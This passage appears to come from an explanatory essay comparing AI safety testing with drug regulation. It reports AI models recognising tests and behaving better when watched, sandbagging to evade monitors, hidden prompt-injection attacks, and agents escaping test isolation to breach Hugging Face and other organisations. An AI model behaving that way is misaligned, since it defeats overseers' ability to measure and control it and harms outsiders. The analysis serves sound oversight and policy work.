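People will also find uses that nobody assessed. If the assessed uses cover 95% of 100 million conversations, five million fall outside them. A developer could publish the share that falls outside and agree to assess any new use once it passes a certain size.

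### Models can recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, whereas a rat's liver would react to a chemical in the same way even if the rat knew it was in a toxicity study. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Propensity evaluations are affected most, because they are meant to find out how a model behaves in ordinary use. Capability evaluations can also go wrong, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test.

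*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the share of test cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The two companies used different tests, so the figures do not show that Anthropic's model was more aware of being tested than OpenAI's.

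A rise like this could make a model look safer without changing how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 4.9%. If it recognises 80%, they will measure 1.8% and might conclude that training had removed most of the misbehaviour.

Counting how often models mention being tested probably underestimates their awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models directly whether each session was a test. Each model answered up to five questions about a session, and its score for that session was the share of answers that indicated a test.

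The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would get a higher score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did better than the same company's older models.

Li and colleagues consider their method to give an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their real sessions came from public collections and may differ from the sessions a company sees.

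The models also mistook real work for tests. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions, and their average score was 0.41 for sessions with a Claude Opus model and 0.60 for those with Gemini models. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore behave well in much of its real use. But it might also take more risks if it thinks its actions have no consequences, so testers can't assume that awareness of a test always makes a model look better than it is.

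OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations makes tests more realistic, but it may leave some clues that the model is being tested. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real sessions with new ones from the model they were testing, and the model that had produced the original session still affected the scores. Their experiment did not show whether such clues change how a model behaves.

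The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, though the model did not always say so. An online summary of the company's research, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

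OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a related ability in GPT-6 Astra. When researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. This result shows what Astra can do under instruction, but gives little information about how often it would deliberately underperform without being instructed to.

Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions a test in which OpenAI used hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding software. A model that recognised the trap could avoid it and still take similar shortcuts elsewhere. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its report that finding no failures in its tests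 does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

Medical researchers have to account for people who change their behavior when they know they are being watched. Hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an inspector, so some hospitals use hidden observers or count how often people use the soap dispensers. Patients in drug trials sometimes throw away pills before an appointment to make it look as if they took them. Researchers can check by measuring the drug in the patients' blood.

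For AI, the equivalent of a hidden observer is monitoring during real use, but that comes after release. The nearest equivalent of a blood test is examining a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite studies in which changing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness also changed the models' behaviour. A tester could suppress those signals and repeat the test. If the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1.8% to 5%, evaluation awareness had probably masked most of the misbehaviour in the first test.

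This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. It is also less reliable than a blood test, because nobody can be sure they have found every signal that matters.

### Users and attackers adapt

A safeguard can work well in testing and fail a month later because someone has found a way around it. This mainly reduces the reliability of results from tests that companies run with their safeguards in place.

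OpenAI tries to allow for this in its tests of Astra. Half the attacks in each of its fixed sets come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in training. OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that adjust their approach after each answer. For those attackers, it counts a defence as successful only if Astra gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts.

In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even after this large improvement, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would probably do better, because they learn from their failures.

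Doctors have faced a similar problem since they began using antibiotics. A few bacteria in an infection may resist a drug, and these survive and multiply while the drug kills the rest. The more often doctors use an antibiotic, the more resistance spreads. Even if the original trial was sound, its result no longer predicts how well the drug will work.

Hospitals respond to antibiotic resistance by continually testing bacteria from patients to see which drugs still work and keeping some antibiotics in reserve. AI companies can likewise keep testing their safeguards after release and limit access to the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's full hacking abilities.

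Doctors also combine drugs, for example to treat tuberculosis. Suppose a patient has a billion bacteria, and for each of two drugs, one bacterium in a million is resistant. Either drug alone would leave about 1,000 survivors. If resistance to the two drugs is independent, only one bacterium in a trillion resists both, so the combination would probably leave none.

An AI company can combine safeguards in the same way. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, and the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But a user who disguises a request in code may fool both, so the rate for such requests could be far higher. Companies should therefore test their safeguards together as well as separately.

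Attackers can adapt much faster than bacteria, since a successful method may be a short text that anyone can copy. But a company can also respond faster than a drug developer, because it can change a filter for all its users at once. It loses this advantage when people download the model and run it on their own computers.

### Tests can cause harm outside the laboratory

Drug trials can injure people who agreed to take part, as the TGN1412 trial did. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, harming a company that had no part in the test.

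METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents went back to April. AISI also found unsanctioned attempts in its own tests, which brings the number of testing organisations whose safety tests reached the real internet to three.

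These incidents mainly affect capability evaluations, because testers give the model powerful tools. Testers can no longer assume that an evaluation is harmless just because the model has not been released.

Biologists have long worked with biological agents that could escape. They assign each experiment to one of four biosafety levels, according to how dangerous the organism is and what they plan to do with it. The strictest laboratories use several barriers, such as sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits, so that a single failure should not release anything. Even so, in 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

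AI testers can use several barriers in the same way. OpenAI says it introduced strict controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, and strengthened them when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It isolated the models more strictly, encrypted stored copies and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules.

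An AI agent is in some ways harder to contain than a virus. A virus may escape through a leaking pipe, but it does not look for leaks. A hacking test rewards an agent for finding weaknesses, and the agent may find them in the barriers around the test. A biologist also usually knows which virus is in the flask, whereas a tester may be running the test because nobody knows what the model can do. The tester should therefore choose barriers that would hold even if the model were as capable as it could plausibly be.

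Strict containment can also make a test less informative. An agent without internet access can't show how well it would use the internet, and it may more easily detect that it is being tested. Testers can build an imitation of the internet, but a more realistic one will cost more.

An AI model can be dangerous before anyone tests it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will steal and use it. A thief who copies an unreleased AI model can use it anywhere, so a regulator that controls only sales would act too late to prevent this.

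### The first cases may be catastrophic

Monitoring after release works only if society can tolerate the first few cases of a harm. If a regulator needs three cases to identify a dangerous drug and each case is one patient with liver failure, it learns of the danger after three people have been injured. If each case were an attack that killed 10,000 people, it would learn after 30,000 deaths. Measuring societal impact is therefore less useful for correcting earlier mistakes when a single case could be so harmful.

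Drug researchers limit early harm by first giving a new drug to very few people. In the TGN1412 trial, the volunteers received their doses within minutes of each other, so all six had already been given the drug when the first became ill. European regulators later advised researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating the next.

An AI company can similarly release a model to a small group before releasing it to everyone else. This helps with harms that appear quickly and stay small. It would not help if someone in the group used the model to make a contagious virus, because the harm would spread far beyond the group.

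### Whether an FDA for AI would work

When a harm is too serious for society to let it happen and learn from it, the usual response is to require proof of safety before release. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether the FDA's system, in which tests are mandatory and the agency can refuse approval, would suit the most advanced AI models. They don't judge whether it is the best system for drugs.

They argue that drug regulation depends on conditions that took decades to develop. The FDA can identify each drug and the company responsible, and knows when a company is running a trial. Researchers know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can estimate how likely each one is. Insurers and the medical profession also make it difficult to sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale.

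AI meets these conditions less well. A government might not know that a small or foreign laboratory was developing a model, although data-centre companies could probably detect very large training runs by the computing power they use. Even if the government knew the developer, it would need people to check the tests. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable oversight of AI developers.

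They consider the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators tested how financial institutions would cope with an economic shock, but they did not test a severe enough fall in house prices.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 by letting the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and the government gained the power to review new drugs in advance only in the 1930s. Governments could likewise start with lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that competition between countries must weaken the rules, because European drug regulators were once more lenient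 than the FDA but moved towards its standards.

But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms could leave the world in a state that is hard to escape, which may be a reason to start with strict rules instead of learning gradually. Their two main points conflict, because a regulator would know least about the risks that give it the best reason to refuse approval.

A government can also learn by starting with strict rules and relaxing them. In the 1970s, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments before anyone had been harmed. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on strict containment, and the American government later relaxed its rules as the work proved safer than the biologists had feared. Officials could easily enforce those rules because much of the research depended on government grants, whereas AI companies mostly spend private money.

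Supporters of approval regulation want the government to have a veto now. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a system in which a company would need permission to sell a model and, in some cases, to develop one. Requiring permission for development would address the risks of theft and dangerous tests. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

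The analyst Alan Al-Qareh said in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He also feared that only the largest companies could afford the tests. He would require developers to buy insurance and pay for any harm they cause.

He is partly right about time, since a short review can miss slow harms. But many tests of dangerous abilities take days or weeks, so a regulator could require them without copying the timetable for drugs. Insurance is less useful against catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards. No insurer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroyed the economy it relied on.

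The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI because it expects large companies to influence the agency and politicians to use it against companies they dislike, but it considers the American government's informal controls worse in some respects. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not easily enforce the order. The institute complains that nobody knew what standard the models had failed or how the company could appeal. Under a formal approval process, the government would at least have to publish its reasons.

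Anthropic has since proposed a much narrower power. Its draft bill would let a federal judge block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt the release of dangerous models.

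Anthropic's draft differs from the FDA's system mainly in who has the burden of proof. Suppose independent testers think there is a 5% chance that a new model could help someone start an epidemic. Under the draft, the government would have to convince a judge that the threat was imminent, and would probably fail. Under an approval system, the company would have to reduce that doubt before releasing the model. When a test is unreliable, who has the burden of proof matters more than the score needed to pass.

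The table lists the six differences by the stage of testing that each one affects most.

| Stage | How AI differs | Reply from medicine or chemistry | What the reply leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The test can harm outsiders | Biological containment | An agent may search for a way out |
| Propensity evaluation | The model can recognise a test | Hidden observers and blood tests | Testers may miss some signs of awareness |
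| Safeguard tests | Attackers adapt | Continual testing and combined drugs, as with antibiotics | One new method may defeat several safeguards |
| Exposure assessment | The system has no stated use | Separate assessment of each use of a chemical | Each use may bring a new hazard |
| Societal impact measurement | The model changes after release | New vaccine strains and pre-agreed change plans | No single score covers every use, and customers make changes too |
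| Societal impact measurement | The first case may be catastrophic | Treating one volunteer first | The harm may spread beyond the first users |
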